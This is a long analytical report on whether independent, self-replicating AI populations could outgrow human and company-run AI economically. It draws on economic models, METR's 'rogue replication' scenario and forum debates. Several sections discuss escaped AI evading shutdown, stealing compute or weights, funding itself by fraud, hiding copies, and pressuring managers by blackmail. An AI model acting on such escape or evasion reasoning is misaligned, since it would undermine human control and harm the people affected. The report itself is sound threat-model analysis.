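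The October 2023 blog post that reproduced Ely and Szentes's abstract suggested other changes, including dropping the assumption of constant returns to scale, because rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. This would limit the total number of machines, but the fixed supply of electricity already does that. Normal machines and variants would face the same rising costs, so the variants could keep their relative advantage.

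The post also suggested allowing a wider range of contracts between people and machines, because the only human strategy in the draft was to destroy a mutant machine if detected. But a contract can help only if the machine responds to rewards, and a machine that follows a fixed h does not. The post also proposed variants that reproduce at the expense of other machines but not of people. The early stage of the existing model comes close to this, since a rare variant displaces normal machines while human consumption hardly changes.

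A more basic objection is that people choose which AI to keep. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to the broader claim that natural selection favors AI, argues that people with foresight can select for traits such as docility, even in a ruthless market. It accepts that AIs reproducing without human supervision could pose a grave danger. Its argument is good where buyers can see the trait they are selecting for. Ely and Szentes's variants spread because buyers can't see the relevant trait well enough, so the two arguments conflict less than they seem to.

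### Machines that respond to prices, and machines that trade with each other

The theorems are from the January 2024 version of Ely and Szentes's paper. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) dates a later version to December 2025. In Pinter's own model, prices can restrain AI more directly. Its agents divide a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. They value both the firm's profit and their score on the task, and these preferences don't evolve.

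When agents divert more capacity, they do less useful work for firms. Workers complement that work, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. But diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that hits all firms. Because the disaster would reduce profits without reducing the agents' scores, this risk makes diversion more attractive. Together, the two effects can produce one equilibrium with little diversion and another with a lot.

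In Pinter's model, firms can also pay for verification. If all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and cancels part of the benefit. More verification therefore doesn't always leave people better off. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification does leave them better off, because it reduces diversion and the risk of disaster without sacrificing useful output.

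Pinter asked four language models to assess a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms to get a sense of scale. Their central assessments implied that agents would divert between 1 and 7 percent of capacity, and the risk of disaster accounted for very little of that diversion. This is weak evidence, since the low diversion comes mostly from the language models' guesses. The diverted capacity also produces no copies in Pinter's model. If it did, the agents that diverted most might gain share, and prices that restrained the average agent at first might not restrain it for long.

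In Ely and Szentes's model, people control the electricity. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) removes human control and asks whether the agents could police each other. His agents run farms that grow either hops or barley, and they have to trade to make beer. Each farm decides how much beer to give to people and how much to invest in taking over farms that have closed. A farm that gives away half its beer has half as much to invest as one that keeps everything, so selfish farms spread.

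Generous farms can resist selfish ones by refusing to trade with them, but only while generous farms are common. Suppose generous farms give away half their beer and trade only among themselves, which leaves the selfish farms to trade with each other. If 20 percent of farms are selfish, a generous farm finds a willing partner 80 percent of the time and invests an average of 0.4 units of beer, while a selfish farm invests 0.2. If half are selfish, a generous farm invests 0.25 and a selfish farm 0.5. Selfish farms invest more than generous ones once they exceed one third of the total.

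Chassang finds something similar in simulations where language models run the farms according to written principles, which they revise after each round. Farms that only shared with people quickly lost out to selfish ones. Farms that also refused to trade with selfish partners lasted longer, but eventually collapsed. The strictest farms, which judged partners by whom those partners traded with, lasted longer still but collapsed more steeply once there were enough selfish farms. The best results came from farms that shared with people and refused to trade with selfish farms only when enough others did the same. These farms avoid the disadvantage of sharing while they are in the minority, but people get little from them during that time.

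All of this depends on the agents knowing each other's principles before they trade, as Chassang's farms do and Ely and Szentes's buyers do not.

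## Does the agent that saves most end up owning everything?

In Ely and Szentes's model, every machine belongs to a firm, so the machines own nothing however common they become. An independent AI population that could legally hold property could also grow by buying shares, chips and land, and spending the income on more of them. People own these assets too, but they spend part of the income on living expenses.

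Suppose all wealth earns the same yearly return, r, after costs such as repairs and the agents' own computing power. If the agents save a fraction s of their returns and people save a fraction z, the agents' growth advantage is:

r(s − z)

If agents save everything, and people save half their income and have no wages, a return of 10 percent gives the agents a growth advantage of 0.05 a year. By the log-odds calculation, the agents need 13.8/0.05 years, or 276 years, to go from one millionth of all wealth to one half. At a return of 100 percent, they need 28 years.

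If the world's households own very roughly $500 trillion, a millionth of all wealth is $500 million, already a large sum. Agents that began with the $60,000 surplus from the opening example would need about 457 years at a 10 percent return, or 46 at 100 percent.

The agents might also earn a different return from everyone else. In the table they still save everything and people still save half.

| Agents' return | People's return | Growth advantage | Years from one millionth to one half |
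|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.05 | 276 |
| 15% | 10% | 0.10 | 138 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.15 | 92 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.025 | 553 |
| 10% | 20% | 0 | Never |
| 150% | 100% | 1 | 14 |

An extra 5 percentage points of return helps the agents as much as their extra saving does when everyone earns 10 percent. But a small investor may well earn less than a large one. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel point out that large investors can spread the fixed cost of good advice over more money. They can also buy into private firms, which held 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. Even if the agents are very good investors, they might not have access to the best deals.

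### How much growth would this take?

People who save half their returns get richer too, which makes the takeover harder than the table suggests. By the time the agents own half of everything, people's wealth has grown a millionfold, so total wealth is two million times its starting level. This is true in both the 276-year case and the 28-year case. If shortages of land or energy stopped growth after total wealth had risen a thousandfold, the agents would own about 0.1 percent of it.

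If people save nothing, the agents can take over with far less growth. At a 10 percent return, they own half of all wealth after 138 years, by which time total wealth has only doubled.

The 28-year figure also assumes that people spend half their return even when it is 100 percent a year. They would then spend 50 percent of their wealth each year, up from 5 percent when the return is 10 percent. If they still spent only 5 percent of their wealth, they would save 95 percent of their return, and the agents' advantage would fall back to 0.05. The takeover would again take 276 years, and no economy could nearly double every year for that long. So 28 years is closer to the fastest plausible case than to a central estimate.

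### The most patient household

The idea that the thriftiest end up with everything is almost a century old. Ramsey (1928) conjectured at the end of *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) proved a version of the claim that the agent that saves most ends up owning everything, for an economy that has stopped changing. The households in his model live forever, earn wages, and can't borrow. Each has a rate of time preference, which is roughly the return at which it keeps its wealth constant. It saves when the return is higher than that and spends down its wealth when the return is lower.

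Suppose people's discount rate is 4 percent, an AI agent's is 1 percent, and capital returns 6 percent after depreciation. Everyone saves at first, but each additional machine adds less to output than the last, so the return falls. Once it drops below 4 percent, people start spending down their capital. The economy settles when the return reaches 1 percent, with the agent owning all the capital and people living on their wages.

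By then the agent has stopped saving and spends its whole return. It owns everything because it will hold wealth at a return that nobody else will accept. Yet it may receive less than half of the economy's income, even though it owns all the capital. Trammell and Patel put capital's historical share of income in developed countries at 20 to 40 percent.

Becker's proof doesn't show that an economy must end up in this state. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, review what happens when households make decisions at separate dates, such as once a year. In some examples impatient households never lose their capital for good, and in one even the most patient household runs out of capital again and again. Mitra and Sorger prove that if households instead adjust continuously, the most patient household owns everything after some finite time, but their theorem gives no estimate of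 how long that takes.

New arrivals can also change the result. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) study an economy where new people keep arriving without wealth. It can settle in Ramsey's divided state, or in one where less patient people own capital too. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move it from the first state to the second.

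If machines can do all the work, building more of them need not lower the return on capital, as it does in Becker's model. According to Hayashi, the standard model with a constant return implies that some households' wealth shrinks toward nothing or subsistence while other households' wealth grows without limit. Several sufficiently patient owners can then keep getting richer at the same time, and their relative shares depend on how fast each owner's wealth grows.

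### A small fund with a better strategy

An agent can also gain on others by investing better. For repeated bets at fixed odds, the best-known formula is the Kelly rule of 1956, which maximizes the average growth of the logarithm of wealth. If a bet pays even money and wins 60 percent of the time, an agent following the rule stakes 20 percent of its wealth each time.

| Fraction of wealth staked | Average gain per bet | Typical growth per bet |
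|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 60% | 12% | −8.1% |
| 100% | 20% | Total loss, sooner or later |

An investor who takes more risk has a higher average gain but still goes broke, like the population that doubled in good months and shrank to 40 percent of its size in bad ones.

In a real market, the more money investors put into an asset, the less each dollar in it returns. Suppose that each year exactly one of two companies, A or B, pays a dividend, with equal probability. The established funds put 70 percent of their money in A and 30 percent in B. A new fund with a millionth of all the money splits its share evenly between the two. All the funds reinvest the same fraction of their wealth.

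When A pays, the new fund's wealth relative to the others is multiplied by 50/70, and when B pays, by 50/30. The geometric mean of the two is 1.09, so the fund typically gains 9 percent a year on its rivals and passes half of all wealth after about 158 years. This rate doesn't depend on the fund's size, because although its growth pushes the price of B up and the price of A down, the established funds pay the same prices. Agents that sell their work lose their advantage as they saturate the market, but this fund keeps its advantage unless the other funds notice its strategy and copy it.

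Researchers in evolutionary finance study which investment strategies take over a market. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a result by Amir, Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé for markets where everyone saves at the same rate. An investor who divides money among assets in proportion to each asset's expected share of total payoffs drives out the others, as long as none of them ends up investing the same way.

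### Patience and accurate beliefs together

Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine saving and investing skill in one number, the survival index:

survival index = ln β − I

Here β measures patience. In their leading example it is also the fraction of wealth a trader keeps each period instead of spending it. I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. For an event with true probability p, to which the trader gives probability q, it is:

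I = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A trader whose index is below someone else's eventually loses almost everything. In the leading example, the log of the ratio of two traders' wealth grows at an average rate equal to the difference between their indices, so the log-odds calculation applies here too.

Suppose people spend 3 percent of their wealth each year and know that company A has a 50 percent chance of paying. Their index is ln 0.97, or −0.0305. An AI agent spends only 1 percent but thinks the chance is 60 percent. Its index is −0.0101 for spending plus −0.0204 for the mistaken probability, which is also −0.0305, so its thrift makes up for its mistake. If the agent thought the chance was 65 percent, it would lose out to people. If it knew the true chance, its index would be 0.0204 higher than theirs, and its share of wealth would grow from one millionth to one half in about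 680 years.

Blume and Easley note that traders with wrong beliefs can, if they are patient enough, drive out traders with correct ones, and prices then stay wrong forever.

These results assume complete markets, meaning that traders can buy a contract on every possible event. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that the results can fail when markets are incomplete. For example, optimists may push the price of an asset so high that sensible investors rightly prefer to spend their money now. The sensible investors then save less than the optimists, and their share of wealth eventually shrinks toward zero. Markets would be especially incomplete for AI agents, since it is hard to imagine an insurer that would cover them against a law abolishing their right to own things.

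The results also assume that the economy doesn't grow without limit. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) shows that in a growing economy it matters how quickly extra consumption loses its value to a trader. A trader who already has enough gains little from being richer later, and so prefers to spend more now. An agent that valued its millionth copy as much as its first wouldn't have this reason to spend, and that would help it most when growth was fast.

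A similar result holds for companies. According to Blume and Easley, Dutta and Radner showed in 1999 that a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends will eventually go bankrupt. Its owners take out any money above a certain level, and a long enough run of losses uses up the rest. Firms that keep more of their earnings have a chance of surviving indefinitely. An AI population with no shareholders could keep all its earnings.

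### People can own the same capital

To dominate, the agents have to outgrow the thriftiest human owners, not just the average one. Suppose 1 percent of human wealth is in trusts that reinvest all their returns, and the agents start with a millionth of total human wealth. If both earn the same return, the trusts stay 10,000 times as rich as the agents, however long both keep growing. Even if everyone else's share of wealth shrinks to almost nothing, the agents' share never rises above about 0.01 percent.

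I think the strongest reason to doubt that saving alone could make a tiny population dominant is that ownership also depends on other things, such as starting wealth. Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who start out richest, save the most, invest roughly according to the Kelly criterion, and can commit themselves and their heirs to continuing. A tiny population would not start out richest. They also expect AI to give equally good investment advice to everyone with the same budget, so a tiny population can't count on investing better than others.

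Trammell and Patel note that AI agents may find it much easier than people to bind themselves to a policy, which might give a self-replicating AI population an advantage in saving. But people can already set up trusts that their descendants are not free to spend. US foundations generally have to spend 5 percent of their assets a year, though Trammell and Patel say there are ways around most of this requirement. Even a foundation that obeyed the rule would lose ground at a rate of only 0.05 a year to an agent that spent nothing.

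Their argument applies once workers are no longer a bottleneck. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) sets out to examine two claims, one of which is that labor's share of income will go to zero. Labor's share matters here because people can save from their wages. If capital returns 10 percent and earns a third of all income, total income is 30 percent of wealth. People who saved a third of their income would then increase their wealth by 10 percent a year, as fast as an agent that had no wages and saved everything.

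*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that human owners will lose their lead anyway. Its main example is the landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power, and lost its dominance within one or two centuries. Landowners could have invested in the factories and railways that produced the new wealth, but most of the gains went to new firms that were hard to recognize in advance and often needed little outside money. Even today, according to the post, nobody can buy a share of every start-up in Silicon Valley.

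One skeptical commenter said that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, but others replied that this average counts only the families that survived wars, revolutions and land reform. A second skeptic argued that people with AI that reliably worked for them would keep most of the capital, because they would know as much about new investments as any independent AI.

The aristocrats lost ground to industrialists, who were people and could legally own their factories. The example is therefore good evidence that wealth changes hands when the economy changes, but much weaker evidence that it would pass to AI. Trammell and Patel expect such turnover to stop once entrepreneurs are themselves "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". The post is about independent AI agents, which could keep what they earn. The disagreement is largely about whether the AI that founds the next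 great company has an owner.

### May an AI own anything?

One commenter on the same post pointed out that the present legal system doesn't recognize AI property rights. An agent can control a cryptocurrency wallet, but it can't go to court if someone takes the money. A person could hold shares on its behalf, but could also keep them for themselves. An agent can hardly save for 28 years, let alone 276, without enforceable ownership.

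Salib and Goldstein (2026) make the best-developed proposal to change this in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue, mainly on safety grounds, that the law should let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for certain harms. They model people and powerful AIs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by permanently disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would do both great harm. With contract and property rights, the two sides could make many small trades over a long period, and each would lose the gains from future trade if it attacked. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes an economic case for the same rights.

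Salib and Goldstein note that corporations already have such rights without being human. But a corporation has shareholders, so its wealth belongs to somebody else. An AI that owned itself would have no shareholders and could reinvest everything indefinitely. The rights that might keep the peace are also the ones an AI population would need to accumulate wealth. If it accumulated a large share, it might need trade with people less, which would weaken the reason for peace.

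A government can take away property rights that an earlier one granted. Suppose the agents have a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything they own to a change in the law. They would have about a 6 percent chance of keeping their property for 276 years, and about a 76 percent chance of keeping it for 28. Spreading their wealth over several countries would help, unless the countries acted together.

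### Taxes

A government could also let AIs own property and tax it. A yearly tax on their wealth only has to equal their growth advantage to stop their share from rising. In the first example, that is 5 percent at a 10 percent return and 50 percent at a 100 percent return. A tax on everyone's wealth would work about as well if the government paid the revenue to people and they invested it.

Trammell and Patel favor a steeply progressive tax on capital, particularly on large inheritances, because people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about their own spending. An inheritance tax would not affect an agent that never dies. A progressive tax might also miss the agents if each copy kept its own wealth below the threshold. The minimum rate of spending they also suggested would work better, since it directly limits how much the agents can save.

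Capital is hard to tax because it can move. An investor can build new machines in another country without shipping the old ones there. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If all new investment goes to the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first in around a decade at a 5 percent return, and in no more than a year at 100 percent. A country that welcomed AI owners could also soon grow too large for the others to punish. The high returns that make a fast takeover possible would therefore also make capital harder to tax.

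If governments managed to limit inequality permanently, Trammell and Patel think the future would belong to whoever had the most children, because saving would no longer let anyone pull far ahead. They are writing about people, who take decades to raise a child. If the law counted each AI copy as a separate person entitled to a minimum income, the agents could increase their share by making more copies.

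## Would independent AI keep pace with the AI that companies run?

Without secure property rights, an independent AI population has to grow by running more copies, and it competes for chips and customers with the AI that companies run. Suppose the population starts with one ten-thousandth of the world's AI computing power, about 2,000 H100-equivalents, and doubles every year. After five years it has about 64,000, or 32 times as many. But if the world total grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows almost 98-fold in that time, so the population's share falls by two thirds, to about one part in 30,000.

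World output, growing 3 percent a year, would rise by 16 percent in that time. If the population's earnings rose in line with its chips, its share of world income would be nearly 28 times as large as at the start. That would be a successful invasion of the world economy, but whether the population could dominate depends more on how it compares with company-run AI. It can hardly earn half of all income while other AI does the same kind of work on thousands of times as many chips.

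A small difference in earnings can separate copies that double every year from copies that keep up with the 2.5-fold growth. In the growth formula, if a copy costs $1 an hour to run and a month's rent to start, 5 percent of copies stop each month, and the copies reinvest everything, they double every year when each earns $1.11 an hour. They keep up with the 2.5-fold growth when each earns $1.13. If a new copy costs ten months' rent, the required earnings are $2.09 and $2.29 an hour.

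Companies, however, can spend more than they earn because investors give them money in return for a claim on future profits. A population of AI with no legal standing can't sell such a claim. According to *Artificial Persons* (2026), corporate investment in AI doubled from 2024 to 2025, reaching $582 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic together almost tripled their spending on computing. The $150 million a year that a population might take from email fraud is about one four-thousandth of that $582 billion. So the premise that independent AI would have far less to spend looks stronger than it did in 2024. It would weaken if investors became unwilling to keep funding companies, because companies would then have to pay for chips out of earnings too.

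*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) simulates an economy where AI agents can replace workers and researchers, and compares it with one where AI remains a tool. The economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average. The best predictors of the gap are the number of agents that a given amount of computing power supports and the rate of investment in computing. In about 2 percent of the simulations, the economy with agents grows more slowly, and in those cases the agents are inefficient and short of computing power. Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and successfully deployed, so his model doesn't include independent AI. But an independent population would be short of computing power from the start, even if its agents were as efficient as any company's.

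### From a test to a threat

AI safety researchers first took up the idea that AI might live off its own earnings largely as a way to measure capabilities. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" by abilities that include making money and using it to get more computing power. The definition doesn't require a model to steal its own weights, because the researchers wanted a threshold that would still put a bound on the risk if somebody else leaked or stole them.

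In November 2024, METR described how such a population might grow in practice, a scenario it called rogue replication. A capable model first gets outside its developer's control, for example because someone steals it. Its copies then earn money and spend it on computing power to run more copies, and the authorities fail to shut them all down. METR found no decisive barrier to the population reaching thousands or even millions of human-equivalents, each being enough AI to do one person's work. Even so, METR gave the threat lower priority.

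These two judgments are compatible. If one H100 could do one person's work, a million human-equivalents would need about 5 percent of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. A criminal organization of that size would be huge, but it would still use fewer chips than OpenAI. If the world total then grew 2.5 times a year for five years, the same million chips would be 0.05 percent of it. Even without a barrier, growth could also be slow. The email fraud income would rent about 10,000 chips, a hundredth of what a million human-equivalents would need.

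METR later treated rogue replication as one of two key precursors of an AI takeover, along with AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 40 minutes. Its pessimistic upper limit for that task length by April 2026 was about 13 hours, and it considered even 20 hours too little for rogue replication. METR also noted that agents do worse in messy real settings than on tests. For example, agents that could solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine.

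METR therefore judged rogue replication very unlikely over those six months, unless the trend broke. That period has ended, so the forecast is not evidence about the models of late 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree about which capabilities an AI would need to escape human control, and at what level, so there is no agreed threshold to check those models against. METR also asked only whether agents could get and defend the resources to run independently, which is an easier test than keeping pace with companies.

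### The case that independent AI falls behind

Users of the forum LessWrong had already argued over much of this. The dispute began in May 2024 under *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, the post in which Segerie put the threshold for self-replication at $1 an hour. He also called for a nonproliferation treaty and warned of a point of no return.

One commenter took the opposite view, arguing that independent AIs would have to work at the fringes of society and constantly fight off people trying to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading AI companies, with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend a lot of money, they would have to deceive the police and society in general. The commenter thought superintelligent AI could do all of this, but that the threat from AI at or slightly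 above human level was overrated.

AI research needs chips for experiments as well as skilled labor. A population of capable agents would have a vast supply of skilled labor, which, as another commenter noted, no criminal group has ever had, but it would be short of chips. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites leading researchers' estimate that if all the most brilliant people in the world worked at one AI company with a hundredth of its present computing power, it would probably make less progress than it does today. The population with 2,000 chips has about 1/850 of the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and it needs most of its chips to earn its rent. The estimate is only a judgment, since nobody has run such an experiment, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects clever agents to make up for missing hardware.

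Companies may also start improving their AI faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers AI that takes over AI research and brings advances forward by years or decades. If this happened inside companies first, an independent population could fall further behind in a few months than it previously would have in years. The same paper warns that automated research could weaken human oversight, so faster progress could make an escape more likely while making the escaped AI less competitive.

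The critic compared independent AI to North Korea's weapons program in a world where the United States and China were racing to build something far worse than nuclear weapons. North Korea might be a real problem, but it would always be much smaller and would fall further behind as the others advanced. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the same example to argue for more alarm. It notes that North Korea has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and suggests that an AI let loose could do the same.

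A billion dollars a year would rent about 67,000 chips, or a third of one percent of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. That is far more than the 2,000 chips in the opening example, but still far from dominance. Unlike a country, an independent AI population that stole on this scale would have no territory or army, at least at first.

### Enforcement that grows with the population

The critic expected a larger population to be easier to find and therefore easier to shut down. In the growth formula, this means that d, the rate at which copies stop running, rises with the number of copies.

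Suppose a population of independent AI earns enough to add 12 percent more chips each month. While it is tiny, it loses 2 percent of its chips each month, and this loss rate rises by one percentage point for every 10,000 chips it uses. The world's total number of chips multiplies by 2.5 each year, which is growth of 7.9 percent a month.

| Chips in use | Monthly losses | Population's monthly growth | Advantage over the world total |
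|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1% | 9.9% | 2.0 points |
| 10,000 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 1.1 points |
| 21,000 | 4.1% | 7.9% | 0 |
| 50,000 | 7.0% | 5.0% | −2.9 points |
| 100,000 | 12.0% | 0% | −7.9 points |

The population gains share until it has about 21,000 chips. It then loses share, although it keeps adding chips until it approaches 100,000. The 13 percent ceiling came from falling prices, which depended on the population's share, so a growing economy left room for more copies. Enforcement depends instead on the number of chips, so this ceiling stays at 100,000 while the rest of the economy grows. Those chips would be 0.5 percent of a world total of 20 million, and 0.005 percent after the total grows 2.5-fold a year for five more years.

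The limit would be looser if investigators tracked money instead of chips, because the same money buys more computing power over time. It would also be looser if governments only pursued populations that did visible harm. One participant in the debate put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs at only about 60 percent, and knew of no law anywhere that forbids an autonomous AI to exist if it obeys other laws. Removing all of them would require the cooperation of dozens of countries, or hacking operations abroad. The public might not be very hostile to agents that behaved like ordinary small businesses, and skeptics would ask for evidence that the agents had hurt anyone.

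That is a good objection to assuming that d rises automatically. But it helps the population mostly in lawful work, where the population competes directly with companies. Fraud exposes the population to less competition from companies, but gives the police a reason to look for it.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes matching the response to the severity of the incident. For the most severe incidents, the measures include shutting down parts of networks, denying the AI computing power and coordinating between countries. The paper also recommends that governments prepare some of these powers in advance. If they did, an AI population's losses would rise steeply once it became dangerous. If they waited, a fast-growing population might become difficult to control before they were ready to act.

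The critic thought it would be hard to stop the agents from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power. Other commenters doubted this, since people can buy or rent chips from many sellers around the world, and some countries would probably keep looser rules. Both could be right, because it is very hard to stop every purchase of eight chips but much easier to stop purchases of a million. Copies hiding on local computers, as in Segerie's scenario, wouldn't get that many chips that way.

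### Hard to remove

Segerie mainly claimed that a downloaded model would be hard to remove. People could keep relaunching it, he argued, so it would have to survive in only one place to spread again. He gave a 60 percent probability to a gradual, irreversible loss of control if AI became able to adapt fully, hide and resist shutdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly claims that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably.

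Calling purges "ineffective" is too strong, because they can reduce a population's share of the world's computing power even when they fail to eliminate it. A purge that removes 99 percent of a population that doubles every year sets it back by a little under seven years. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold each year, it will be about 440 times as large by the time the population recovers its old numbers, and the population's share will be less than a four-hundredth of what it was before the purge.

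One of the more careful commenters who took the threat seriously thought that roughly human-level AIs might be difficult to shut down completely even if the whole world tried, and compared them to insurgencies and hacker networks. But the commenter did not expect them to get 5 percent of the world's chips, and thought their position would worsen over time as manufacturers handled the newest chips with more care. Most of the critic's arguments do not refute this prediction that independent AIs would persist at a negligible scale.

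A small, permanent population could still do a lot of damage. Segerie granted that an AI nobody could remove might be a nuisance rather than an existential threat, though he expected people to die. The critic replied that such harm would be very small next to the benefits of AI, and that the millions of models companies were going to deploy, some of them on sensitive work such as improving AI, were a greater worry. Another commenter compared this reply to dismissing a snake bite because one is holding a live grenade. That is a fair complaint about priorities, but it doesn't show that the independent population would be any larger.

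### When companies sell the same work

So far this report has discussed the companies mainly as rivals for chips. Another comment on *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* argued that they would also take away the income that independent AI depends on.

If an agent can earn more than its running costs, its owner can keep the difference. So before any AI operates independently, somebody will start a company that sells an agent's work. The company makes a profit and rents more computing power. It lets the agents learn from experience in ways that increase profit, and then lets them handle some of the work of renting servers and starting new copies. People keep enough control to shut down copies that malfunction. The company then owns a replicating AI population, which needs only abilities that independent AI would also need.

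As more companies do this, they undercut each other's prices and bid for the same chips. As with Hanson's copied lawyers, competition removes most of the surplus that pays for new copies, and the money goes to customers or chip owners.

The comment concluded that independent AI can survive only where it can sell its services for more than the cost of computing. This is true, but competition doesn't have to push prices all the way down to that cost, because firms also have to pay staff, taxes and investors. If competition lowers the price to $1.05 for work that costs a firm $1 in computing, the extra 5 cents covers those other expenses. An independent population with the same $1 running cost could spend the 5 cents on new copies. If each new copy costs a month's rent and 5 percent of copies are lost each month, as assumed earlier, the population can replace its losses but not grow.

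| Population's running cost per hour | Earnings needed to hold its numbers | Earnings needed to keep pace with 2.5-fold growth | Result at a price of $1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.90 | $0.95 | $1.02 | Gains share |
| $1.00 | $1.05 | $1.13 | Steady numbers, falling share |
| $1.10 | $1.16 | $1.24 | Shrinks |

To keep pace, the population needs running costs of about $0.93 for every $1 the firms pay. It might save money by having no staff of its own. But it would probably pay more for computing than a large company with a long contract, and customers might want a discount for dealing with a supplier they could not sue. Its costs seem more likely to be above the firms' than below them, though nobody has measured either.

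Stolen computing power is an exception. One commenter suggested that AI good enough at hacking could take over most of the computers on the internet, and so have more computing power than law-abiding companies. However, most of those computers don't have AI chips. Five companies own 71 percent of AI computing power, and an owner who loses the use of a chip that rents for $15,000 a year has a good reason to find out why. Theft therefore raises d, even though it makes c very low.

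The comment also warned that company-run AI could become self-replicating without crossing an obvious red line, because each step is ordinary business. Before such AI could gain much power against its owners' wishes, it would have to win over the managers by payment, persuasion or blackmail. AI of some kind could therefore dominate even if independent AI stays tiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a related distinction between AI that actively undermines human control and a passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too much.

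### Better models without research

An independent population might not have to improve its own models, though the critic assumed it would. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run the model, including an AI population that has done no research. Segerie wrote that open-source developers were somewhat behind on computing power but not far behind on technique. In the discussion, he added that they would also find ways to compress models and run them on ordinary equipment, because people would want useful agents.

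If open models stay six months behind the best ones, a population that always switches to the newest open model also stays about six months behind, however fast companies improve their models. This weakens the premise that independent AI falls ever further behind in quality.

Independent AI's lag can be expensive even if it stays constant. In the next table, better models triple the work a chip can do in an hour each year, and competition among companies sets the price of work so that the newest model earns $1.10 per chip-hour. Renting a chip costs $1 an hour.

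| Age of the population's model | Work per chip, compared with the newest model | Earnings per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| New | 100% | $1.10 |
| 1 month | 91% | $1.00 |
| 3 months | 76% | $0.84 |
| 6 months | 58% | $0.64 |
| 12 months | 33% | $0.37 |

A population whose model is more than about a month old can't pay its rent. Older models lose less income in real markets, where many jobs don't need the best model and customers still pay for older ones. The same lag would also reduce earnings less if progress were slower. At a 1.5-fold improvement a year, a three-month-old model would earn $0.99 and almost break even.

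The population could avoid the lag by paying a company for access to its newest model, but it would then depend on a supplier that could detect it and cut it off. Theft also came up in the debate, since AI with good hacking skills might steal the companies' progress instead of matching it. One theft would bring the population up to date, but it would fall behind again as the companies improved their models, so it would have to keep stealing.

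A population that swaps its weights for those of a new open model passes on only its instructions, accounts and money. The new model may follow those instructions differently. For instance, it might refuse to continue a fraud, or it might spend the surplus on something other than copies. A company can test a new model for months before relying on it, but a population that has to earn its rent each month would have less time.

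Open releases also help the population's competitors, since any firm can run the same model. A release that makes the agents more productive therefore also brings more sellers into their market. The population gets a better model for free, but much of the benefit goes to its customers.

### If the companies slow down

Several of the critic's opponents accepted that independent AI would normally fall behind. They worried about a period when governments or companies held AI back because it had become too dangerous, since independent AI would not have to stop.

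A slowdown would have to last a very long time to change the population's share of computing power much. Suppose the population with one ten-thousandth of the total kept doubling every year while the companies stopped adding chips altogether. Its share would rise from 0.01 percent to 0.0103 percent after two weeks and 0.02 percent after a year. It would take over 13 years to reach half, and by then the population would be using about 20 million chips. Factories would have had to keep making chips throughout the freeze and supply nearly all of them to the population.

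A pause in training is a much weaker measure than this freeze. Pauses such as those at OpenAI in August and September 2026 delay better models, but a company that pauses keeps its chips. Pauses therefore weaken the premise that companies will always improve at full speed, but barely affect the premise that companies have vastly more computing power.

A long pause in the companies' progress could matter more for quality. If an independent population's models were a year behind when the pause began and improved at a fifth of the companies' former speed, they would catch up after five years. The population would still have a tiny share of the world's chips, but its agents would earn as much per chip as anyone's, and their chances of escaping enforcement might improve.

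The critic answered that a world able to pause AI development could also restrict independent AI. One opponent disagreed because AI companies have employees, which makes their projects comparatively easy to track and shut down. A population of agents may have no employees, and a government would have to find the agents before it could stop them. This seems right if the goal is to remove the agents completely, which is probably harder than pausing AI development. But to keep the agents' share small, governments only have to keep them away from large numbers of chips, and any pause strict enough to last for years would probably involve controls on chips anyway.

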